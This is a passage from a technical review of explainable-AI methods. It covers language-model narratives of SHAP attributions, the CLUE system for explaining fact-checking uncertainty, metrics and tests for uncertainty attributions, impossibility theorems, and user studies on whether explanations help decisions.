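Invented causes are much harder to catch. One text explained why a football team was unlikely to win a man-of-the-match award. The table gave the team's 22 fouls a negative score, and the text added that the fouls probably reflected poor discipline, which may have disrupted the team's rhythm. Nothing in the table supports this, but the text passes the check because it gives the right sign for the fouls. Our loan text would pass for the same reason. It gives the correct rank, sign and value for both inputs, and the check doesn't cover the claim about repayment or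 the false claim about a score of 1.5.

He and Martens have the language model list the reason the text gives for each input, but their program doesn't use these reasons. The table contains no reasons to compare them with, since an attribution score measures how much an input contributed to the output, not why. Checking the reasons against known facts would catch some false ones, but it would miss a reason that is true of the world but plays no part in the model. For example, people who have had loans before may well be more reliable borrowers, but reliability plays no part in the worked network, which only adds, subtracts and applies ReLU.

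Earlier researchers tried to test such reasons by their perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. This didn't work when the reasons were part of a full paragraph, and He and Martens got uninformative results when they repeated the test. Even if the test worked, it would probably favour familiar reasons, which are the ones a language model is most likely to invent.

The simplest remedy is to tell the writer to leave out reasons or clearly mark them as background. But this also removes much of what makes a text easier to follow than a table.

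### Explanations for doctors

Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, deliberately add background knowledge. Their system predicts whether intensive care patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital. To explain a prediction, it gives a language model the SHAP scores, the patient's notes, related entries from a medical terminology and a curated list of what each measurement usually means. Ordinary code prepares the sections on the most important inputs, with their values and effects, which leaves less room for mistakes. The language model then combines everything in a summary.

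One summary links high blood urea to cardiorenal syndrome, in which heart and kidney problems make each other worse. It also attributes low blood oxygen to probable fluid in the lungs. Both interpretations may be medically sound, but the SHAP scores show only how the measurements affected the predicted risk. A doctor could easily mistake them for the model's reasoning.

Another language model, gpt-oss:20b, judged the summaries and a plain text version of the SHAP scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

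| | SHAP text | NEURON summary |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Plausibility | 0.707 | 0.852 |
| Usefulness | 0.502 | 0.823 |
| Helps the reader make sense of the case | 0.270 | 0.793 |
| Average | 0.558 | 0.807 |

The summaries seemed much more helpful but hardly more faithful. Sun (2026) warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching how the model reached its decision. No clinicians took part in the NEURON evaluation, though Chandrasekaran and colleagues plan a study with them. The team also generated the summary 30 times from the same patient data, so the small differences between runs don't show how well the system works for other patients.

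NEURON has no step that compares the finished summary with the scores, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues don't report how often the summaries contain errors. They do report that the language model introduced outside information despite strict rules. Some summaries from a small model, gemma3:4b, stated that a patient was receiving dobutamine and dopamine when the patient was receiving neither drug. Checking the values would catch this kind of error, but not a wrong diagnosis that the language model gives as the reason for a correct value.

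### Who gets the errors

An average error rate can hide that some people get worse explanations than others. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) studied written explanations for people who had received an unfavourable decision about credit, employment or education. They took 100 cases from each of four data sets and had five language models explain the three inputs with the largest SHAP scores. The classifiers never used protected attributes such as sex, age or race.

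The language models wrote each text under three conditions: with the person's real protected attribute in the prompt, without it, and with a changed value. If the text changes when only the attribute changes, the difference can't come from the classifier or the other inputs.

Van den Bulck and colleagues found significant differences between groups in every data set and with every language model. Differences in faithfulness came from the ordinary inputs, because certain values led the language models to write plausible but false statements and were more common in some groups than in others. Removing the protected attribute therefore wouldn't solve this problem, but using a more faithful language model did.

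Other differences appeared when the prompt contained the protected attribute. Some texts then contained less explanation, or a more negative description of the case, for groups that have historically faced discrimination or that people associate with worse outcomes. Withholding the attribute mostly removed these differences. The explanations can therefore be unfair even when the classifier is fair and its SHAP scores are correct, so the texts are worth testing separately.

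### Finding the passages behind a model's uncertainty

The systems described so far explain predictions. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) instead presents CLUE, a system that explains why a language model is uncertain about a verdict. An unrelated method that searches for a similar input with low uncertainty is also called CLUE.

A language model takes a claim and two pieces of evidence as input and assigns a probability to each of three verdicts: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or does neither. The entropy of these probabilities measures the model's uncertainty. Suppose the claim is that vitamin D prevents colds, and that one study found fewer colds among people who took it while another found no difference. If the probabilities are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, the entropy is 0.95, close to the maximum of 1.10.

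CLUE looks for related passages in the model's attention heads, the components that determine how much the model draws on one token when it processes another:

1. Find the attention head in the last layer that matters most to the verdict.
2. Take two of the three texts, such as the two pieces of evidence. For each token in one and each token in the other, average the attention in both directions.
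3. Treat these averages as the strengths of links, and use a standard clustering algorithm to find groups of closely linked tokens. Neighbouring tokens in a group form a passage, so each group gives a pair of passages, one from each text.
4. Rank the pairs by their average attention.
5. Ask GPT-4o whether the passages in each pair agree, disagree or are unrelated.
6. Put the three highest-ranking pairs into a prompt, and ask the original model for a verdict and an explanation of its uncertainty.

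In the vitamin D example, CLUE might select "fewer colds" and "no difference" and label them as disagreeing. The explanation should then mention that conflict.

A second version of CLUE also steers the model's attention while it writes. In 100 attention heads, CLUE multiplies the attention to all tokens outside the selected passages by 0.01 and rescales the total to 1. A head that originally put 20% of its attention on the passages now puts 96% there. CLUE chooses the heads by switching off each one in turn and measuring how much the entropy changes, averaged over 300 examples.

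CLUE uses the entropy only for this choice of heads. It takes the passages from the head that matters most to the verdict, so it could select passages that influenced the verdict but had little to do with the model's uncertainty.

### Does the seed improve the explanation?

Sun and colleagues compared both versions with a prompt that asks the model to find the three most influential pairs of passages itself. All three methods use the same language model and three worked examples in the prompt, so the comparison directly tests whether seeding helps. They ran the comparison with Qwen2.5-14B, OLMo-2-13B and Gemma-2-9B on 600 cases each from HealthVer, which contains health claims with extracts from scientific abstracts, and DRUID, which contains claims with longer texts from the web.

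The faithfulness test inserts a random adjective or adverb into the input, then records how much the entropy changes and whether the explanation mentions the added word. A faithful explanation should be more likely to mention an added word that changes the entropy than one that doesn't. The score is the correlation between the change in entropy and whether the word is mentioned, calculated from 12 insertions per case.

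| Data set and model | No passages supplied | Passages supplied | Passages and steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthVer, Qwen | −0.028 | 0.006 | 0.033 |
| HealthVer, OLMo | −0.100 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| HealthVer, Gemma | −0.105 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| DRUID, Qwen | −0.080 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
| DRUID, OLMo | −0.130 | 0.014 | 0.099 |
| DRUID, Gemma | −0.120 | 0.043 | 0.098 |

Supplying the passages raised the score in all six cases, and steering raised it further. Without the passages, the explanations more often mentioned words that made little difference. The direction of the effect is convincing because it is the same for every model and data set.

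But the explanations are only weakly faithful by this measure. Even a correlation of 0.102 accounts for just 1% of the variation in the entropy changes. The score differs significantly from zero at the 1% level in four of the six cases with passages and steering, and in two with passages alone. The calculation treats the 12 insertions into the same case as independent, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

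The advantage also holds for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a different type of model trained to reason step by step. Its score on HealthVer rose from 0.12 without passages to 0.18 with passages and steering. It did better than Qwen even without help, so the choice of model can matter as much as the seed.

Part of the advantage could come from GPT-4o, a stronger model than the ones that wrote the explanations. When Qwen labelled the pairs itself, its scores with steering fell from 0.033 to 0.025 on HealthVer and from 0.102 to 0.076 on DRUID. Both are still well above the scores without passages, so GPT-4o isn't the main reason for the improvement. Comparing against a prompt with three randomly chosen pairs would show whether the attention scores pick out the right passages, or whether any three passages would help the model to be specific.

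The explanations also used only part of the seed. With steering, Qwen's explanations included 44% of the supplied pairs on HealthVer and 28% on DRUID, while OLMo's included 23% and 15%. Many explanations discussed other pairs instead. With steering, these made up at least 70% of the pairs in OLMo's explanations.

Sun and colleagues inspected 150 pairs from HealthVer and found that 35 contained an incomplete or vague passage, such as "D" instead of "vitamin D". GPT-4o labelled 21 of the 150 pairs incorrectly, and 13 of those appeared in the final explanations. No later step compares the explanation with the evidence, so faulty pairs can reach the reader.

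### What the human raters preferred

Twelve people recruited online ranked the three kinds of explanation for 40 claims. Each person saw ten claims with the evidence, the model's verdict and its numerical certainty. All the explanations came from Qwen.

Sun and colleagues report that raters put CLUE first for overall quality 68% of the time, compared with 33% for the prompt without passages. This may not show a preference for CLUE, because the 68% appears to combine its two versions. If raters had ranked the three explanations at random, one of the two CLUE versions would have come first 67% of the time.

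The average ranks give a better comparison, where 1 is best:

| | No passages supplied | Passages supplied | Passages and steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.03 | 1.89 | 1.87 |
| Consistency | 1.88 | 1.78 | 1.82 |
| Little redundancy | 2.05 | 1.91 | 1.83 |
| Coverage | 1.97 | 1.78 | 1.76 |
| Overall quality | 1.97 | 1.91 | 1.93 |

CLUE did slightly better on every criterion, but the difference in overall quality was tiny. The raters also agreed very little with each other, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of the task. The ratings suggest that the passages didn't make the explanations worse for readers, but there are too few ratings, and they are too inconsistent, to show much more.

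CLUE also covers only uncertainty that comes from conflicts between passages. If the evidence is incomplete or the model lacks the necessary knowledge, there may be no such conflict. CLUE still prompts the model to explain its uncertainty by referring to the supplied pairs, so the model could attribute it to a harmless difference in wording.

### Uncertainty scores for ordinary classifiers

None of these systems turns the uncertainty attributions of an ordinary classifier into text. CLUE explains uncertainty, but it works with passages inside a language model. The systems based on SHAP can describe any table of inputs, but they explain predictions. Someone may have built such a system, since all the parts exist. For example, Iversen and colleagues apply SHAP to a network's variance output. This gives every input a sign and a rank, so the checking program from He and Martens could use the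 scores without any changes.

Sobol indices would need a different check because they have no sign. In the earlier example where x1 has a first-order index of 91%, a text could correctly say that x1 causes most of the uncertainty, but not that x1 counted against the applicant. A program could find and reject any statement that an input counted for or against the applicant.

Invented causes could do more damage in an explanation of uncertainty than in an explanation of a prediction, because the cause of uncertainty determines what to do about it. If x1 is uncertain because applicants skip the field, we should ask them for the missing number. If the training data contained too few similar applicants, we should collect more data. We can't tell from x1's score alone which cause is the real one, but a language model could easily write a confident sentence giving either.

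## How can one tell whether an explanation of uncertainty is correct and useful?

We can write down both of our ensemble members, the worked network and the rule y = 2·x2, so we know that they disagree at (0, 1) because of the missing entry for x1. Nobody can do that for a large network, so there is usually no correct explanation to compare a new one with. Researchers instead test what should follow if the explanation is correct. For example, correcting the input with the highest score should reduce the uncertainty.

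### Removing inputs

Most published tests of uncertainty attributions build on this idea. Like the Deletion test for images, they replace the highest-scored inputs with stand-in values, but they track the uncertainty instead of the class score.

The result of a removal test depends on the stand-in values. If we start at (0, 1) and take the stand-ins from the ordinary application (2, 1), replacing x1 brings the variance of the predictions to zero and replacing x2 changes nothing, so the test supports an explanation that attributes the uncertainty to x1. If both stand-ins are 0, the test supports one that attributes it to x2. Integrated gradients produced the same two attributions with these stand-ins as baselines. A removal test therefore tends to confirm an attribution that uses the same baseline, even when that baseline is a poor choice.

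The earlier objection that removal creates unrealistic inputs applies here too. Suppose an applicant has the inputs (1, 0.5), where our two members agree. In the training data x1 was always larger than x2, so an x2 of 2 is ordinary for someone whose x1 is 3. But if we remove this applicant's x2 by replacing it with 2, we get (1, 2), where the members predict 3 and 4, so the variance rises from zero to 0.25.

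One reply is to draw the stand-in only from applicants who have the same values for the remaining inputs. If x1 is 1, x2 would then stay below 1 and the members would still agree. Sarpong and Commey point out that this requires estimating how the inputs depend on each other, which is difficult when there are many inputs.

Another reply is to retrain the network after each removal, so that the stand-in values appear in its training data. Wang and colleagues did this with their colorectal cancer model, removing the inputs with the highest uncertainty scores. The retrained models were generally better at telling patients with cancer from those without when the inputs were chosen using egRUE rather than the plain rebuilding errors. The researchers conclude that egRUE is better at finding the inputs that are really uncertain. But a method that chose useless inputs would also do well on this test,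 because removing them wouldn't hurt the model's performance. The retrained network is also no longer the one we wanted to explain.

A network can also be trained from the start to handle removed inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model that learns by filling in masked tokens. The share of masked tokens varies from none to all during training, and the developers argue that the model has therefore learned what a missing token means. This answers the objection well, but it doesn't help with the many networks not trained this way.

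### Planting a known source of uncertainty

If we add the uncertainty ourselves, we know which input should get the highest score. The earlier experiments with random inputs and artificial noise used this approach. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, by Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, reviews several other experiments of this kind. In one, Brown and Talbert trained a model on artificial data with two inputs that stayed within fixed ranges. They then tested it on examples with an input outside its range, and counted how often that input got the highest uncertainty score.

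An explanation can fail such a test without being wrong. If both of our members had learned y = 2·x2, a score of zero for x1 would be faithful to the ensemble, and the error would be in the uncertainty estimate. Passing the test shows only that the explanation works for the kind of uncertainty that someone planted, which is usually a change to one input at a time.

Some researchers instead check whether the scores match their expectations. Brown and Talbert, for example, assumed that an uncertain input should count against the prediction. Schiller and colleagues object that the unusual size of a very large house makes its price estimate uncertain, but is also the main reason for the high price.

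### Repeating the calculation and changing the input slightly

Two further tests don't need a known answer. We can repeat the calculation with a different random seed, or change the input slightly, and see whether the explanation stays roughly the same. These tests can expose an unreliable method, but a program that gives every input the same score every time would pass both.

A correct explanation can also change abruptly. At (1.01, 1) our members agree at every nearby point, so the standard deviation of their predictions has derivatives of 0 for both inputs. At (0.99, 1) the derivatives are −0.5 and 0.5. Both explanations are correct, but a stability test would count the difference as a fault.

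### Eight metrics for the same explanations

Schiller and colleagues combined these tests into a framework with five properties and eight metrics. Two of the comparisons have one version that uses cosine similarity, which compares the overall pattern of two lists of scores, and another that uses rank correlation, which compares only their order.

| Property | Metric | Better if |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Removal: uncertainty during removal of the highest-scored inputs | Lower |
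| Consistency | Repeatability across random seeds (cosine and rank) | Higher |
| Continuity | Instability: largest relative change in the scores, divided by the relative change in the input | Lower |
| Compactness | Complexity: entropy of the scores | Lower |
| Conveyance | Rank improvement of an input after a large change to it | Higher |
| Conveyance | Similarity to a delta-method calculation (cosine and rank) | Higher |

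The team coined "conveyance" for how reliably uncertainty reaches the scores. To measure rank improvement on tabular data, they move one input to four standard deviations above its mean. If that input rises from fourth place to first, the improvement is (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75. If it falls from first to fourth, the result is −3, so falls count much more than rises.

They tested the framework on a network that predicts wine quality from 11 inputs and one that recognises MNIST digits, with 100 test samples in each of five training runs. The ensemble members came from MC dropout or from dropconnect, which switches off random weights instead of neurons. The attribution methods for the wine network were LRP, integrated gradients (IG), the gradient multiplied by the input, SHAP and LIME. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on random variations of the input. The scores for the wine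 network are below, with dropout first and dropconnect second:

| Metric | LRP | IG | Gradient × input | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 1.115 / 0.898 | 1.119 / 0.891 | 1.124 / 0.897 | 1.219 / 0.941 | 1.209 / 0.947 |
| Repeatability, cosine | 0.976 / 0.976 | 0.979 / 0.988 | 0.979 / 0.987 | 0.964 / 0.961 | 0.947 / 0.948 |
| Repeatability, rank | 0.961 / 0.965 | 0.967 / 0.975 | 0.966 / 0.974 | 0.005 / 0.014 | 0.128 / 0.115 |
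| Instability | 24.1 / 45.9 | 25.9 / 35.3 | 26.2 / 43.5 | 4.5 / 4.9 | 510.4 / 172.8 |
| Complexity | 1.722 / 1.689 | 1.704 / 1.624 | 1.695 / 1.567 | 2.378 / 2.375 | 2.356 / 2.357 |
| Rank improvement | 0.715 / 0.715 | 0.719 / 0.695 | 0.719 / 0.702 | −0.498 / −0.501 | −2.012 / −2.011 |
| Delta method, cosine | 0.873 / 0.987 | 0.916 / 0.994 | 0.711 / 0.993 | 0.626 / 0.622 | 0.682 / 0.729 |
| Delta method, rank | 0.875 / 0.976 | 0.899 / 0.983 | 0.689 / 0.983 | 0.041 / 0.003 | 0.156 / 0.119 |

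SHAP and LIME scored poorly on most metrics, as the team had predicted. Both rely on random sampling here, and the framework treats variation between explanations as uncertainty in the prediction, even when the sampling causes that variation. The team included the two methods to test whether the metrics would detect this known fault.

The order of SHAP's scores was almost random from one run to the next, with a rank correlation of about 0.01, but their cosine similarity was 0.96. This is possible because the scores were nearly equal, and two lists of nearly equal numbers have a high cosine similarity whatever their order. SHAP's complexity was 2.38, close to the maximum of 2.40 for 11 inputs. SHAP also had the best result for instability, even though the order of its scores was almost random.

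On the removal test, which the field relies on most, SHAP differed from the best method by only 9% with dropout and 6% with dropconnect. Passing this test is therefore weak evidence for an explanation, because the test hardly penalises an almost random order.

The rank improvement was much more sensitive. Its average over all 11 inputs would be 0.73 if the altered input always ranked first and −2.02 if it always ranked last. LRP and the two gradient methods therefore almost always ranked it first, while LIME almost always ranked it last.

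The results for the digits were less clear. All four methods (LRP, the two gradient methods and a gradient-based version of SHAP) had nearly the same removal scores, from 0.745 to 0.749 with dropout and from 0.490 to 0.512 with dropconnect. When the team inverted the colours of 25 patches in each picture, the rank improvement was negative for all four methods, between −0.14 and −0.44. The team can't say whether the explanations or the metric failed.

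Dropconnect had better removal scores on both data sets. But it applied only to the last layer, while dropout applied to all the linear layers, so we can't tell which technique is better.

### Agreement between methods

The team also checked whether two attribution methods do well and poorly on the same samples. The second comparison in the table is whether a metric ranks the methods in the same order across samples. All values are rank correlations.

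| Metric | Same samples: wine | Same samples: digits | Same order of methods: wine | Same order of methods: digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| Repeatability, cosine | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Repeatability, rank | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Instability | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Complexity | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Rank improvement | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
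| Delta method, cosine | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Delta method, rank | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

Because agreement on samples is low, a good result for one method on a particular case is weak evidence of how another method did on it. The team doesn't regard this as a fault in the metrics, since the methods work differently. To choose between methods, they recommend complexity, the rank version of repeatability and the two delta-method comparisons, which order the methods most consistently.

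A metric can be consistent and still be wrong. In the delta-method comparison, scores do better when they match a linear approximation, which can itself be wrong. The comparison's results also had almost no correlation with the rank improvement, although both are supposed to measure conveyance. The team says the two metrics capture different aspects of it and recommends using several metrics together. It describes the experiments as illustrations because they cover only two small networks.

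### What ignoring covariances hides

Schiller and colleagues score each input by variance alone, using only the diagonal of the covariance matrix described earlier. This can put the inputs in the wrong order. Suppose four linear members have these attributions for three inputs:

| Member | A | B | C | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
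| 4 | −2 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Variance | 4 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A and B always cancel, so C causes all of the disagreement, but the diagonal ranks C last. If a removal test follows this ranking and starts with A, nothing cancels B and the variance rises from 0.25 to 4.25. The team suspects that removal sometimes adds uncertainty because it produces unfamiliar inputs, but here it adds uncertainty even if the new input is ordinary.

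Repeatability, instability and complexity can't reveal this mistake because they depend only on the diagonal. The delta-method comparison can't either, since it compares one diagonal with another.

### Noise in the explanation itself

The delta-method comparison builds on *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI* (Chiaburu, Bießmann and Haußer, 2025), which treats the explanation as a function of the input and the weights and estimates how far noise spreads through it. The paper compares the delta method's estimate with the spread of explanations for randomly altered inputs or weights. To get a single number, it divides the average variance of the scores by the squared length of the original explanation.

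The tests used an MNIST classifier and a network that predicts cars' fuel consumption, with ten samples from each data set. The noise had standard deviations from 0.000001 to 0.5.

For noise in the weights, sampling and the delta method agreed for every attribution method and noise level. This is limited evidence for the delta method, because the noise affected only the last layer. If no nonlinearity follows that layer, the gradient of a ReLU network is linear in the layer's weights, and the delta method is exact for linear functions.

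Noise in the inputs produced three patterns:

- The two calculations agreed for occlusion, which covers part of the input and records the change in the output. On the car data they also agreed for integrated gradients and for the gradient multiplied by the input.
- On the car data, both calculations gave zero for plain gradients when the noise was small. The same was true for guided backpropagation, a variant that drops negative signals.
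- On the digits, all the gradient-based methods varied by the same large amount however small the noise was, while the delta method predicted that the variation would shrink.

The worked network can reproduce the last two patterns. The gradient is (0, 2) everywhere around (2, 1), so small noise doesn't change it. The point (1, 1) lies on the kink, so even the smallest noise makes the gradient jump between (0, 2) and (1, 1), and each of its entries has a variance of 0.25 at any noise level. Chiaburu and colleagues also trace the effect to ReLU, because it disappeared when they removed the ReLUs from the digit classifier.

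Chiaburu and colleagues suggest that a large difference between the two calculations may be a sign of an unreliable explanation. That seems reasonable, but agreement between them is weak evidence that the explanation is reliable. At (2, 1), both calculations correctly give the gradient zero uncertainty, yet the gradient still leaves out x1.

### Testing scores by intervening inside a model

When a score explains a prediction, researchers can sometimes check it by changing the part of the network it refers to. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, did this with GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that represents the model's internal activity as a combination of a few of 32,768 features. They trained two classifiers to predict from these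 features whether a film review was positive, then calculated SHAP scores for the classifiers.

The paper tested the scores by strengthening each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measuring the change in the difference between the model's scores for "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word. The size of a SHAP score had a correlation with the size of this change of 0.26 for the linear classifier and 0.28 for a small neural network. The paper calls the 0.26 correlation moderate, but even 0.28 accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the ranks. The sign of the scores did not predict the direction of the change, with correlations of −0.05 and −0.16 that could be due to chance.

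SHAP, integrated gradients and the gradient method agreed with each other much more closely than with the measured effects. For the neural classifier, the correlations between the methods were between 0.42 and 0.80. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that their answer is right.

In another test, the researchers edited sentences so that they knew where the change in sentiment came from. When they added a clause expressing sentiment, the SHAP scores picked out the affected feature in 79% of random pairs of one affected and one unaffected feature. When they deleted the only emotional word, this fell to 52%, hardly better than guessing, although the model's output moved in the expected direction in 77% of the pairs.

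Part of the mismatch may come from the experiment's design, because the SHAP scores explain the added classifiers, which can use features that GPT-2 does not use to predict the next word. The experiment also covers only one old model and one task, and it tests explanations of predictions rather than uncertainty. But explanations of uncertainty often use the same attribution methods, and they must get the direction right to show whether an input raises or lowers the uncertainty.

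### Theoretical limits

Some problems would remain even with perfect tests. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for fairly flexible kinds of model, including neural networks, the scores from some attribution methods can be no better than random guessing for inferring how a model behaves. The result applies to methods that are complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline, and linear, meaning that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

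Our two ensemble members show how this can happen. At (2, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives both of them the scores 0 and 2. If x1 falls to 0, the worked network refuses the application and the rule still approves it. Someone who sees only the scores can't tell which will happen.

The theorem shows that the scores can fail, but not that they usually do. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest defining the question precisely and then answering it by running the model repeatedly. Suppose we want to know whether asking the applicant for x1 would settle the decision at (0, 1). We can run both members with x1 set to several plausible values, such as 1, 2 and 3. The members agree each time, so asking would settle the decision, and we can find this out without an attribution.

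*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Complete here means that the ranking orders every pair of inputs. Suppose x1 and x2 are nearly identical in the data, and one model learns 2·x1 while another, equally accurate, learns 2·x2. A faithful ranking puts x1 first for one model and x2 first for the other, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both. The paper proposes combining an ensemble of models as a compromise. The instability is less of a defect for uncertainty attribution, because disagreement between equally good models is what we want to explain.

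*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports that scores for single inputs fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, but that scores for groups of inputs can succeed. This fits our ensemble, where the disagreement depends on the difference between x2 and x1 and so should be attributed to the two inputs together.

### Do people make better decisions?

An explanation can pass every technical test and still be useless. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment with 208 people recruited online. Each person saw eight claims, each with an AI system's verdict, the system's certainty as a percentage and two pieces of evidence they could open. They had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. Half the verdicts were wrong.

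The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first read explanations of the system's uncertainty, which came from the fact-checking version of CLUE with some edits by the researchers. The second read explanations of the verdict, and the third saw only the verdict and the percentage.

| | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was correct | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
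| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Opened all the evidence | 55% | 57% | 83% |
| Rated helpfulness (1 to 5) | 3.80 | 3.88 | 3.32 |

The explanations didn't significantly change how often people relied on the system, whether it was right or wrong. They didn't change people's confidence or trust either. People still rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful than none, so such ratings can be a poor measure of benefit. They also opened less of the evidence, though this didn't measurably harm their decisions.

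This is a credible null result, partly because the team includes developers of CLUE. The experiment was large enough to detect a medium effect but could have missed a small one. Warren and colleagues suggest the evidence made up for the differences between the explanations, so an explanation might matter more where people have nothing else to check. Some participants also found the explanations of uncertainty contradictory, so better texts might have had more effect.

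Other studies measured confidence. The medical experts who tested egRUE didn't make a second decision after seeing the explanation, so we don't know whether they would have made fewer mistakes. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), expert users tried different designs of a system that advises on nurses' schedules. Displaying the uncertainty significantly lowered their confidence in their decisions, which would be an improvement if they had been overconfident but harmful if it made them reject good advice. Participants liked explanations of the advice itself, and said they trusted the advice more and were more willing to act on it. The study leaves open how to explain the uncertainty so that people can understand and act on it.

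A more direct experiment would measure the action that the explanation should guide. In the loan example, we could show three groups of loan officers the application at (0, 1) with the standard deviation. The first group would see no scores, the second would see the correct scores for x1 and x2, and the third would see those scores swapped. If the explanation is useful, the second group should ask for the missing entry more often than the other two.
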